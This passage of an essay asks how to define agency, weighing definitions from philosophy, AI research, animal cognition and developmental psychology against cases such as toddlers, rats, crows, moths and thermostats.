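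Findings about children's choices at the end of the task also conflict. Schulz and colleagues asked participants to estimate the rewards of five hidden tiles, say how sure they were, and then pick one. The younger children were more inclined than adults to pick tiles they felt unsure about. But Meder and colleagues did the same with even younger children, who tended to pick tiles they felt surer about, although the evidence for this was weak.

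Information about a new tile is useful only if there are clicks left to act on it, so a child who wanted information only to earn more should use the last click of a round on the best tile she has found. Meder and colleagues found that average rewards tended to fall late in the round on the smoother grids, which suggests that children kept exploring when there was little left to gain. Some were visibly excited when they uncovered a new tile. They may have wanted to see what was under it even if knowing wouldn't help them earn more.

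Seeing something new differs from learning something, but a hidden tile on the grid is both unfamiliar and uncertain, so a bonus for novelty could easily be mistaken for a bonus for information. An experimenter could separate the two by using something that stays unpredictable however long people study it. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, people searched for a goal in an environment with traps and a region where their actions had random results. They learned to avoid the traps, but they spent more time in the random region during the second half of their first search than during the first half. Someone who only wanted to learn how the region worked should have lost interest after seeing that it was random, while someone drawn to unfamiliar places might well have kept going back. A version of this experiment with young children would show whether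 they, too, prefer novelty to information.

Neither motive explains the spiral very well. The children could see the stickers and the whole path, so they learned little about either by walking it. Starting with the twelve drawers was also the less informative choice, because opening one and finding it empty left eleven more to check. Diggs-Galligan, Chu and colleagues, in *Explore, Exploit, Create*, likewise argue that the value of information doesn't explain how rich and varied children's play is.

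A defender could say that the children were learning what it feels like to walk in a spiral. But this explains their behavior only if the defender can also say when they should have learned enough to stop. Six children went round twice and one five times, so the answer can't be "after one lap" for everyone. If every lap a child walks counts as learning, then "learning" explains no more than a utility function that gives the highest score to whatever the child does.

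The same objection applies to invented goals. "She wanted to go round five times" explains nothing if we say it only after the fifth lap. But we can often guess a child's rule from her first few steps and use it to predict the rest. We could put a cushion on one of the dots and see whether she steps over it to the next dot or gives up on the spiral. We could move the stickers to the edge of the carpet and see whether she goes straight to them or still follows the dots. If she can talk, we could also ask her the rules before she starts. An invented goal that passed these tests would be as real as wanting a biscuit, even if it lasted only two minutes.

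### A ladder of agency

If children can invent their own goals, we might count this as a sign of greater agency. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, divide agency into four levels: goal-directedness, goal-switching, goal-generating and agent-determinism. At the highest level, a system's behavior depends on laws of the agent as a whole as well as on the laws that govern its parts. They say philosophers usually assume this level when discussing free will and morality.

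On this ladder, a moth that always tries to escape from bats might be on the first level, the toddler who leaves the tin for the cat on the second, and the child who walked round the spiral backwards on the third. A definition that requires one fixed goal would then reverse this order, because the systems with the most agency would be the least likely to qualify.

Ohmura and colleagues also propose a mechanism. The lower part of the system consists of continuous quantities, such as neural activity and limb positions. The upper part is a list of symbols that forms an equation, such as XY = YX. The lower part keeps adjusting itself to reduce the difference between the two sides of the equation, much as a thermostat reduces the difference between the actual and set temperatures. A separate rule changes the list of symbols, which creates a new difference to reduce and starts the system moving.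 Because this rule can rearrange the symbols into new equations, the system can produce goals that nobody gave it.

This would help distinguish a child from a thermostat, whose goal seems to come from whoever turns the dial. Nobody told the child to walk backwards, so that goal is more plausibly her own than one she pursued for an adult.

But even a simple machine can produce its own goals. A toy robot that picks a random spot on the carpet every minute and drives efficiently to it would seem to reach the third level. A rat that presses a lever only for food it wants might never get past the second, yet most people would surely call the rat the clearer case of an agent. Ohmura and colleagues admit it is not yet clear how a system would arrive at "meaningful" goals, which the robot lacks. They also say it is unclear how an experimenter could intervene on the upper level in a real brain, so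 we cannot yet use their mechanism to test a child.

Children choose when to invent goals, whereas the robot would drive to its random spots no matter what else was at stake. The four- and five-year-olds took the direct route when an adult needed the stickers and saved the spiral for play. As Chu and Schulz point out, few children would walk twice as far to the school bus just for fun.

The three-year-olds' results are harder to interpret. More than half started with the larger set even when they needed the ball or the button for something, and only 12 of 29 could say which set was easier. They may not have compared the sizes, or may have been unable to resist the larger set. But Chu and Schulz suggest that three-year-olds may also be more inclined to play even when someone gives them a practical task. If so, these children did badly on a test of goal-directedness because they had replaced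 the experimenter's goal with one of their own.

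## Must an agent plan?

Whether the three-year-olds were playing depends on what was going on in their heads, so we can't tell just by watching them search. Under some definitions, being an agent also depends on what goes on inside, because an agent has to arrive at its actions in a particular way.

### Searching for the best option

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". They were writing about AI and did not offer this as a definition of agency, but it makes precise the common idea that an agent considers its options and picks the best. Hubinger described the approach as "very mechanistic" on the podcast AXRP (2021).

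Suppose a four-year-old wants the biscuit tin on top of the fridge. She is an optimiser if she thinks of climbing on a chair, asking her grandmother or throwing a shoe, imagines how each would turn out, and picks the chair. If she drags the chair over only because she did so yesterday, she is not an optimiser, at least on this occasion, even if her movements are the same.

The definition excludes the bottle cap because nothing inside the cap searches for anything, although the person who designed it did. Hubinger and colleagues say that most organisms, such as plants, just follow rules of thumb that evolution has selected. Humans also search for ways to reach their goals, which lets them do things that are quite new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers. Rats, crows and infants might or might not meet the definition.

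However, the definition also covers a satnav, which compares routes and picks the fastest, though few people would call it an agent. It also covers the algorithm that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting the network's numbers to improve its score. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that the definition does not distinguish this kind of step-by-step improvement from planning.

Ngo also finds it unclear what a human brain represents explicitly, if anything. A programmer can point to the line of a satnav's code that calculates how long a route will take, but it is hard to say what the equivalent is in a brain. Humans may not meet the definition if it requires something like that line of code, but even a worm may meet it if brain activity only has to depend somehow on how good an option is. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient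 for a system to have a coherent objective.

### Traits and components

Ngo still thinks we should look inside, because a system can try to reach a goal without taking the best actions, and its mistakes can hide what it was trying to do. Ngo proposes six traits, each of which comes in degrees:

- self-awareness: understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world
- planning: considering many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones
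- consequentialism: choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale: taking account of effects that are far away or a long time ahead
- coherence: being united behind the plan it judges best
- flexibility: adapting its plans when circumstances change.

A system can have a lot of one trait and little of another. Ngo thinks most animals have some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence, and that a satnav is slightly consequentialist because it sends drivers around traffic jams. Humans lack coherence when they feel conflicted about something.

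Wentworth includes the thermostat in the bottom layer of agency, then adds components that help a system reach its outcome from more starting points, or reach a more specific outcome. Some of these components concern how the system is organised. It may have specialised parts, like an animal's organs. It may avoid working against itself. A cell would work against itself if it used energy to turn one chemical into another and back again. The system may also split a problem into parts, as when someone who has run out of milk thinks about how to drive to the shop without thinking about which shelf the milk is on.

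Other components are closer to what we usually call thinking. A world model is something inside the system that keeps track of what is outside it. General-purpose search is the ability to work out a plan for almost any task, from assembling furniture to mounting an invasion. Wentworth also lists language and reflection, which means having oneself in one's world model.

A world model can be very simple. The bacterium *E. coli* contains a molecule whose concentration roughly tracks how fast the surrounding sugar is increasing or decreasing. The bacterium presumably does not use this molecule to compare plans, so a world model alone is weak evidence of planning.

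### What a rat's brain does before a run

Some of the most direct evidence of planning in animals comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. It contains "place cells", each most active when the animal is in a particular place. When a rat stops moving, its place cells sometimes fire in rapid sequence, as if the rat were running along a path. Researchers call this replay, and if they record enough cells at once, they can work out which path it represents.

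In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded from four rats, up to 250 cells at a time. The arena was two metres square and had 36 wells. On each trial, a rat first had to find liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well. It could then get more from a "home" well, which changed only between days. For the first 19 trials of each day, the unpredictable well was always a new one, so the rat had to find a new route home.

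The 2,028 sequences lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 cm and 2 m. When a rat was away from home, the sequences ended at the home well more often than at any other. They also matched the path the rat was about to take much better than the path it had just taken, even during the first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences matched that path, and the home well featured less in them.

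Other experiments link hippocampal activity to what a rat does next. According to the review *The content of hippocampal "replay"*, Singer and colleagues found that once rats had learned a two-choice maze, replay just before a choice showed the correct path more often than the wrong one. *Wandering tales* describes rats that had learned to alternate left and right turns. While they ran in a wheel between trials, hippocampal activity signalled which way they would turn next.

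But *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya et al., 2021) found no such link. Four rats searched an eight-arm maze for the one arm that contained a large reward. After a rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the reward moved to another arm without warning. Before each choice, the rat had to hold its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it time to plan. Replay during these pauses didn't make the rat more or less likely to visit the arm it represented. It mostly showed places that had reliably provided food, even if they no longer did, and places the rat had not visited lately. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps store memories instead of guiding the next choice.

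*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* likewise reports that most replay in four rats happened at the main reward site between trials. Very little replay happened where the rats had to choose, although one rat twice replayed a path up an arm where it risked a shock, and then took the safe arm. That could be deliberation, but it is hard to conclude much from two events.

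The tasks may explain the difference between the first two experiments. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats knew where they wanted to go and needed a new route, while Gillespie's rats knew every route and needed to decide where to go. Replay may help rats find a route but not choose a destination.

Even the more favourable result is not good evidence of search as Hubinger and colleagues define it. A sequence that shows the path a rat is about to take might be a plan the rat has already settled on, or just a reminder of where the chocolate is. To show search, researchers would need to find that the brain runs through several routes and then chooses the best. But even if replay had nothing to do with planning, nobody would conclude that the rat isn't an agent.

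### Saving a tool for later

Another way to test for planning is to offer an animal an object it will not need until later. Several studies of planning in birds rely on scrub-jays' habit of storing food. But *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) reports the objection that these birds may have a specialised memory for storing food, in which case their success is weak evidence of a general ability to plan.

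Apes and ravens don't depend on stored food in the same way. Mulcahy and Call taught orangutans and bonobos to use a tube or a hook to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus, let each ape choose one of four objects, only one of which would work, and sent the ape to another room. An hour later, or 14 hours later in one experiment, the ape could return and use the object. Kabadayi and Osvath gave ravens a similar choice, with delays of 15 minutes or 17 hours. The right object was either a stone that worked an apparatus or a bottle cap that the raven could trade with a human. In some tests, the raven also had to pass up a small piece of food to take the right object. Both apes and ravens tended to choose correctly.

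However, they had already learned that this object led to food. Lind shows with a mathematical model how that could be enough. The model stores a value *v* for each behaviour in each situation, and a value *w* for the situation itself. When a behaviour leads to a new situation, both values move some of the way towards the new situation's value:

Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of the new situation, w′ is its learned value, and α is the speed of learning, which can differ between the two equations.

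Suppose food has a value of 10, everything else starts at 0, and α is one half. An ape uses a tube in the apparatus twice and gets food each time. The value of being at the apparatus rises to 5 and then to 7.5. If picking up the tube next leads the ape to the apparatus, the value of picking it up rises from 0 to 3.75, although no food came immediately. The value of picking up a useless object stays at 0. The ape will then tend to take the tube without picturing how it will use the tube an hour later.

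Lind simulated both experiments in this way and reproduced their main patterns. The apes' and ravens' choices are therefore weak evidence of planning, though the animals may still have been planning. *Great apes can defer exchange* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans can keep an object to trade for food later, but it acknowledges that they may have picked the object because training had so often rewarded them for it.

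Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, tried to rule out this explanation by making the most rewarded object the wrong one. Crows first learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They then learned a routine in which they saw the tube for a minute, waited five minutes next door, chose one of five objects, and returned to the tube ten minutes later. In the test, the experimenters replaced the tube with the platform or the dispenser, so the stick, which had earned the most food in this routine, no longer worked.

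One crow chose correctly 9 times out of 10, two did so 7 times, and a fourth 3 times, while random choices would have been right twice on average. The other five of the original nine crows had failed to learn the tools or the routine. A crow could also have remembered the platform for five minutes and picked the stone because it had learned that the stone and platform go together, without expecting to return to it. Boeckle and colleagues concede that they can't fully exclude associative learning, and suggest visibly removing or destroying the apparatus before the crow chooses. A crow that was planning should then take the piece of apple instead of the tool.

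Another experiment tested whether crows had a plan before they began to move. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* looks only at trials in which a crow took a tool and used it at once, without carrying it around to inspect the options. One crow chose correctly in 12 of 14 such trials and another in 14 of 18, more often than expected by chance. A year later, two crows scored 20 out of 20 and 16 out of 20.

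Young children can do badly on such tests. Boeckle and colleagues describe a study in which children saw a problem and later chose between two attractive objects, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at random, although they remembered the problem. The crows that passed had about 20 trials to learn the routine, so this does not mean that crows plan better than four-year-olds. But if an agent had to pass this test, most four-year-olds would not qualify, including some who can say what they want.

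### Which traits do they have?

The table applies Ngo's traits to a rat, a crow, an infant in her first year and a four-year-old. The judgements are rough and rely partly on the experiments on learning, habits and play.

| Trait | Rat | New Caledonian crow | Infant | Four-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Some: learns what its lever presses do | Probably some | Some: moves the arm that works the mobile | Yes: can talk about herself |
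| Planning | Disputed | Probably, for simple tool use | No good evidence | Yes, in familiar situations |
| Consequentialism | Yes, except when acting out of habit | Probably | Partial: responds to effects she can see | Yes, though not on every test |
| Scale | Remembers the day's goal | Keeps a tool for ten minutes | Very limited | Limited: may not choose the right tool for later |
| Coherence | Partial: habits can conflict with what it wants | Little evidence | Little evidence | Partial: her goals change quickly |
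| Flexibility | Yes: finds new routes | Yes: changes tool with the task | Some: learns new movements | Yes: makes up rules and keeps to them |

All four presumably have a world model in Wentworth's undemanding sense. The crow and the four-year-old can also split a problem into parts, such as getting a tool or a chair and then using it. Only the four-year-old comes close to general-purpose search, because she may work out how to do a new task when an adult describes it. Language helps her a great deal, and Wentworth notes that a toddler can learn what "apple" means from about three examples.

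The infant shows these traits least, yet an infant who slows her hand and steers it towards a toy is surely trying to get it. It seems better to treat the traits as making an agent more capable than as requirements for being an agent.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello takes a similar view in *The Evolution of Agency*. Its abstract describes psychological agents as organisms that work as feedback control systems. They pursue goals, make informed decisions about how best to do so in the current situation, and monitor how well they carry out those decisions. On this account, our ancestors were agents long before they had the most sophisticated kind of agency. Tomasello assigns goal-directed agency to early vertebrates, intentional agency to early mammals, rational agency to early apes and shared agency to early humans.

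Crows do not fit neatly into this sequence, because their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 300 million years ago, before mammals existed. If crows do plan, something like the agency of mammals or apes must have evolved separately in birds.

A child's abilities also seem to develop in stages. She guides her hand to a toy in her first year, begins to act on the value of an absent outcome at about two, and chooses a tool for a later problem at about five. The ages depend heavily on the tests, but the order suggests that a child pursues goals for years before she can plan the way tool-saving experiments require.

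### What competence reveals

An agent that can reach enough different goals must know how its world works, even if it never plans. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They consider an agent that we can give any goal from a large set. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

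According to the theorem, we can then work out how the world responds to the agent's actions just by giving it goals and seeing what it does. Suppose we want to know how often the mouse slips left on the ice when it tries to step right. We have it try ten times and let it choose between two goals, which are to land on the right at most r times or to land there more than r times. Each goal requires a different first move, so we can see which one it has chosen.

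If r is 0, the mouse should choose "more than r", since it will almost certainly land on the right at least once. If r is 10, it should choose "at most r", which it can't fail. Somewhere in between, it should switch. If it lands on the right 75% of the time, a perfect mouse switches when r reaches 8. Someone who knew nothing about the ice could infer from this that the chance of landing on the right was between about 74% and 84%. We can repeat the procedure for every action in every situation to build a model of the mouse's world.

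If P is the true probability of some result and P̂ is our estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 if the agent can manage goals with 100 subgoals, and 0.22 if it can manage 10. With only two subgoals, the limit is 0.65, which is almost useless for estimating a probability.

The original proof assumes that the agent always does the same thing in the same circumstances and can see everything relevant. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, so acting randomly doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its world. Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals required, although it still grows exponentially with their length. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that isn't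 told which task or environment it faces, so what it knows about them must be in its memory of what has happened so far.

We can infer little from these results about an animal that is good at only a few things. A moth that escapes from bats need not be able to do anything else, and nobody can give it the goal of turning left at most seven times out of ten. A four-year-old can follow instructions but would lose count long before 100 subgoals.

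Richens and colleagues also prove that even a perfect agent does not need a model if its goals concern only the result of its next action. It only has to know which action is most likely to work. A mouse that knows it should step right to get the cheese does not need to know whether it will slip one time in four or one time in twenty.

Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show that an agent with a model uses it to plan. A long list of reactions could contain all the same information. A system that fails to reach many goals may still have a model. For example, a toddler may know where the biscuits are and what would happen if she pushed the chair to the fridge, but be too small to push it.

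Finding a model may still be easier than the theorem suggests. Richens and colleagues trained a program in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. The program failed completely at some goals, but it did well enough on average that they could still recover a fairly accurate model. One could try something similar with rats by teaching them many tasks in the same maze. However, this would test what the rats know about the maze, and a rat that knew only the way to the water would still be going there to drink.

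### Does it matter what happens inside?

Frankfurt's two spiders can move identically, which is one reason to look beyond behaviour. But to tell them apart, we only need to find out that strings are moving one of them, not whether the other considered several routes across the ground.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) argues that if we infer agency only from behaviour, we end up treating behaviour as if it were agency. It gives the example of the best poker player at a table, who may lose because of bad cards. This is a good reason not to judge a system by one result, but we could discover her skill by watching her play more hands.

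Looking inside a system is most useful when we can't test it in enough situations. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that has learned to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It may be looking for doors or for red things, and its behaviour so far fits both. We could find out by giving it a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. If we can't do that, we might be able to predict what it will do from how it scores its options. This helps us identify the program's goal, but it doesn't show that a system without such a score has no goal.

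Kagan and colleagues propose a condition that concerns the inside of a system but does not require planning. They divide systems into three classes. A Class I system simply reacts to its input. A Class II system also has a memory, but always processes information by the same rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes because of what the system has done:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

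The system turns its input I into a response R by the rule T, with some random error ε. The function G then uses the response to update the rule for next time. Kagan and colleagues say that only Class III systems can be agents, and that not all of them are.

An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet this condition because nothing it does changes how it responds to temperature. Biological nervous systems meet it, so rats, crows and infants presumably do too. But a simulated electronic component whose sensitivity changes with its recent activity also meets it, and nobody would call that component an agent, so the condition can't be sufficient for agency.

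The condition resembles the requirement that an agent learn within its lifetime, but it is weaker, because the changes don't have to make the system better at anything. It is also hard to apply, because whether something counts as a memory or a rule depends on how we describe the system. We could treat the component's changing sensitivity as part of its memory, updated by a fixed rule, and the component would then be in Class II. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats", which also just switch on and off, in Class II. They reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, but their classes seem to depend on one.

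It is hard to imagine a discovery about a toddler's brain that should persuade us that she never acts. If researchers found that she does not score her options, we should conclude that agents don't have to. A discovery about the lucerne moth could matter more, because we are less sure that it acts. If a loud call always set off a tumble in the same way, whatever the moth's history and current state, that would be a good reason to call the tumble a reflex. If its nerves' response also depended on how much it had to lose by breaking off what it was doing, we would have more reason to say that it was trying to escape, even if it never considered another plan.

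## What do the wrong verdicts show about the concept of agency?

Some definitions will count the moth as an agent and others won't, whatever researchers find in its nerves. The table applies nine definitions to six cases. The infant is a baby just old enough to reach for a toy. "Depends" means that the definition leaves open something that decides the answer, or that nobody has run the necessary test. The verdicts on the tree are the most speculative.

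| Definition | Dog | Infant | Three-year-old | Dodging moth | Tree | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran's conditions, with goals of its own | In | In | In | In | Depends | Out |
| Intentional stance | In | In | In | In | Depends | Depends |
| Flint's optimising system | In | In | In | In | In | In |
| Kosoy's optimisation plus learning | In | Depends | In | Out | Out | Out |
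| Adapts to changed consequences within its lifetime | In | In | In | Depends | Out | Out |
| Goals explain it better than reactions | In | In | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Every choice fits one utility function | Out | Depends | Out | Depends | Depends | In |
| Scores above zero on MEG | In | In | In | Depends | Depends | In |
| Searches internally for the best option | Depends | Depends | Depends | Out | Out | Out |

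The utility-function definition does worst, because it is the only one that clearly accepts the thermostat and rejects the three-year-old. Most of the others face a trade-off. Definitions loose enough to clearly accept the infant, such as Flint's, tend to accept the thermostat too. Requiring internal search excludes the thermostat but leaves it unclear whether even the dog is an agent.

Two definitions largely avoid this by adding a requirement that the thermostat doesn't meet. One requires learning, which makes it unclear whether the moth qualifies, and the other requires that the system have its own goals. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025) similarly holds that organisms can generate their own rules, and it counts all organisms as agents, which would include the tree. Including the tree may not be a mistake. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) counts only some goal-directed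 systems as agents, but allows that sunflowers turning to follow the sun may well be agents.

### Can we trust our sense of what is an agent?

These verdicts look wrong because they clash with what most people would say, so it matters how people reach their own verdicts. People need very little evidence to do so. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a film, about two and a half minutes long, of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she once called the large triangle "he". All the others saw living things, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man's girl turns up with another man.

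People see agency in even simpler displays. *When shapes are more than shapes* (Torabian and Grossman, 2023) describes experiments in which a single moving line looked more alive if it turned to point along its new path when it changed direction. In another demonstration, arrows that kept pointing at a target seemed to be hunting it, although they moved at random.

Babies also see goals in moving shapes, and they seem to expect efficiency. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) reported this in one-year-olds in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, and later work found it at nine months. Csibra (2003) explains the method in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*. Infants repeatedly watched a ball jump over an obstacle to reach another ball. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer when the ball made its usual jump than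 when it went straight across, even though the straight path was new to them. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. Infants who had first seen the ball jump with the obstacle behind it, where the jump served no purpose, did not develop this expectation.

One-year-olds could even work out a ball's goal without seeing the ball reach it. They watched a big ball follow a small one and take a detour when the small one slipped through a gap too narrow for the big one. After the experimenters widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the big ball still took the detour. Csibra argues that infants can do this by relating what the ball does to its surroundings and to where it ends up, without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

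According to *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, babies between 7 and 12 months may not see a goal in an inefficient action. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* reports that infants who have seen an agent approach an object efficiently expect the agent to keep approaching that object when new ones appear. A baby might therefore be surprised when the two-year-old abandoned the biscuit tin for the cat, and might not realise that a child going round the spiral wanted the stickers. If adults keep some of this bias, it could help explain why defining agents as optimisers seems natural, and why playful children then look like exceptions.

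Our intuitions can therefore mislead us into seeing hunters in randomly moving arrows or missing the goal of a child who takes a detour. These intuitions may also be unique to humans. *No evidence that monkeys attribute mental states to animated shapes* reports that monkeys did not watch films of animated shapes the way humans do, although some of the shapes acted out mockery and seduction, which may mean nothing to a monkey.

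But these films don't justify distrusting every intuition about agency. Heider and Simmel made theirs by moving cardboard shapes a little between exposures, so the goals behind the movements belonged to Heider and Simmel and not to the shapes, as with Frankfurt's spider on strings. A viewer can't test for this by interfering with the film. If we moved the target of the randomly moving arrows, they would turn to point at it but get no closer, and we would stop thinking of them as hunters. When we move a dog's bowl, the dog goes to the new place. People who live with dogs and toddlers run tests like this every day, and these tests are a much better basis for a verdict than two minutes of film.

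We have had far less practice with moths and single cells. The John Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) discusses a film in which a white blood cell seems to chase a bacterium. It grants that our story about the chase feels dangerously anthropomorphic, but asks why we should accept purposes in ourselves and rule them out in simpler organisms. That question is a good reason to test the cell, but it isn't evidence that the cell would pass.

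### Should insects be the standard case?

The philosopher Don Ross keeps the demand for consistent choices and gives up the intuition. In *Why people are atypical agents* (2002), he argues that our model of an agent should be a simple system that pursues goals and responds to feedback, such as an insect, rather than a competent adult. In his view, people are agents only by extension, as countries and companies are.

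Ross (2006) explains in *The economic and evolutionary basis of selves* that, in economic theory, an agent is anything whose behaviour fits a small set of consistency axioms, for as long as it fits them. Ross thinks that a whole insect fits them fairly neatly throughout its life. But a person's preferences keep reversing, so a person is one agent for a while and then another. The toddler in the kitchen, who wanted a biscuit and then the cat, would be two agents in quick succession.

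Ross allows for a few local contradictions, but he asks what evidence could show that a system is pursuing any of its goals if they contradict each other everywhere. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't exclude children, since even the 7-year-olds chose snacks far more consistently than they would have by chance.

Insects, such as the honeybees and wasps in *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, also make inconsistent choices, which is a more awkward problem for Ross. According to *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making*, even empty feeders affected honeybees' choices. A simple nervous system doesn't guarantee consistency, since Iwanir and colleagues traced the inconsistent choices of *C. elegans* to effects within single sensory neurons.

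Ross could attribute some of these contradictions to hunger. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that an animal has to sample its options, which can change how hungry it is, whereas an experimenter can tell people about theirs. But the same explanation would often apply to a toddler. If changes of state don't stop an insect from being one agent, it is hard to see why they should make a child two agents.

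Ross (2012), in *The Economic Agent*, compares economists' concept of an agent with their concept of income. To an economist, income is not salary but the most someone could have spent in a year without ending it poorer. Economists needn't give up their concept of income because it differs from salary, or their concept of an agent because it differs from a person. But then their concept of an agent doesn't compete with the ordinary one. Ross accepts that in the Western tradition the typical agent is a single person over the course of a mature life, and his arguments give us little reason to revise that idea outside economics.

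Counting two agents in the kitchen also leaves out the connection between them. The child who chases the cat remembers where the biscuits are, and what she learns from the chase will affect what she does the next time she wants a biscuit. We can explain this only if we talk about one child.

### More or less of an agent

We could also distinguish dimensions or levels of agency instead of asking whether something is an agent. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell warns against using definitions to sort things into agents and non-agents, because he doesn't think agency is that kind of phenomenon. His colleague Henry Potter suggests finding ways to measure different dimensions of agency. Tomasello likewise describes several types or levels, as do Ohmura and colleagues, who expect researchers to disagree about which level should be called agency.

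If agency comes in degrees, counting a thermostat as an agent is less of a problem, because it might have a tiny amount of agency, the infant more and the dog more still. This requires a way to rank them. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions for AI systems: how rigid their preferences are, how independently they operate, and how persistently they pursue a goal. A thermostat's preferences never change, and it will keep heating a room all winter, while the toddler gives up on the biscuits after half a minute. The thermostat therefore ranks above her on rigidity and persistence, though she would rank far above it on learning or on inventing new goals. To say which of them has more agency overall, we would have to decide how much each dimension counts, and people who disagree about the definition will disagree about that too.

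A scale of agency also needs a zero, because otherwise we can't tell from a thermostat's low score whether it has a little real agency or none. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes real agents from organisms that merely act as if they were agents, and complains that "agency" is often just a fancy word for the ability to respond differently in different conditions. In his Quanta Magazine essay, Philip Ball insists that a hare running from a fox is genuinely trying to escape, and notes that it did not have that goal before the fox appeared. The timing can't be what makes the hare's goal genuine, though, because a thermostat also starts heating a room only when the room gets cold.

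### Does it depend on a frame?

Abel and colleagues argue that even a score would be meaningless without a chosen frame. They support this by examining the four conditions for agency one at a time.

We can draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings in different places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick, which we could treat as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, when a computer program learns by trial and error using a neural network, we could count the whole network as the agent or only its last few layers, and the choice can affect which policy is best. One could also ask whether the chair that a four-year-old pushes to the fridge is part of the child or part of the surroundings.

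An agent must also be the source of its own action. A bird seems to flap its own wings, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball gets the energy from the ball. Abel and colleagues make this requirement exact using Kenton and colleagues' causal definition, under which whether something counts as an agent may depend on which reasonable set of variables we choose.

The third condition is having a goal, but even a rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing observers that it is a rock. Researchers can rule out such goals by preferring simple ones, or by asking whether the goal helps explain what the system does. Abel and colleagues reply that these principles are further commitments, which do not come from the system itself.

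The last condition is adapting to the goal. In 1963, Lotfi Zadeh argued that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. Abel and colleagues cite a more recent theorem showing that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behaviour we decide are meaningful. Since an agent must meet all four conditions, they conclude that agency also depends on a frame.

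The examples show that we have to make choices before we can say whether something is an agent. Abel and colleagues also claim that these choices are arbitrary, which the examples don't show. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both speeds are facts. Some choices are also better than others. The biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that the parts of an organism maintain one another, which would give us a reason to draw the boundary around a dog's heart, lungs and legs and leave out its lead.

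Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that the choice could depend on how well a frame helps us predict or explain behaviour. If so, the choice would matter a good deal for the thermostat and perhaps for the moth, but hardly at all for the dog, because it's hard to think of a frame that predicts what dogs do without referring to their goals.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

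*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether from behaviour or from a system's internals. Several of its examples target MEG. In one, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese may behave just like one wandering about. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

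These cases are less damaging than they seem. The mouse scores zero in both because no option is better than another. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score in such a grid, so every mouse counts as maximally directed towards the missing cheese. But a zero only means that we lack evidence, and we can get some by adding cheese and observing the mouse again.

They also imagine a stone in place of the mouse. A tightly swaddled baby behaves much like the stone and would also score zero, though unwrapping the baby would reveal the difference. Kagan and colleagues make the related point that a brain's capacity for agency isn't reduced when the body can't carry out what the brain intends.

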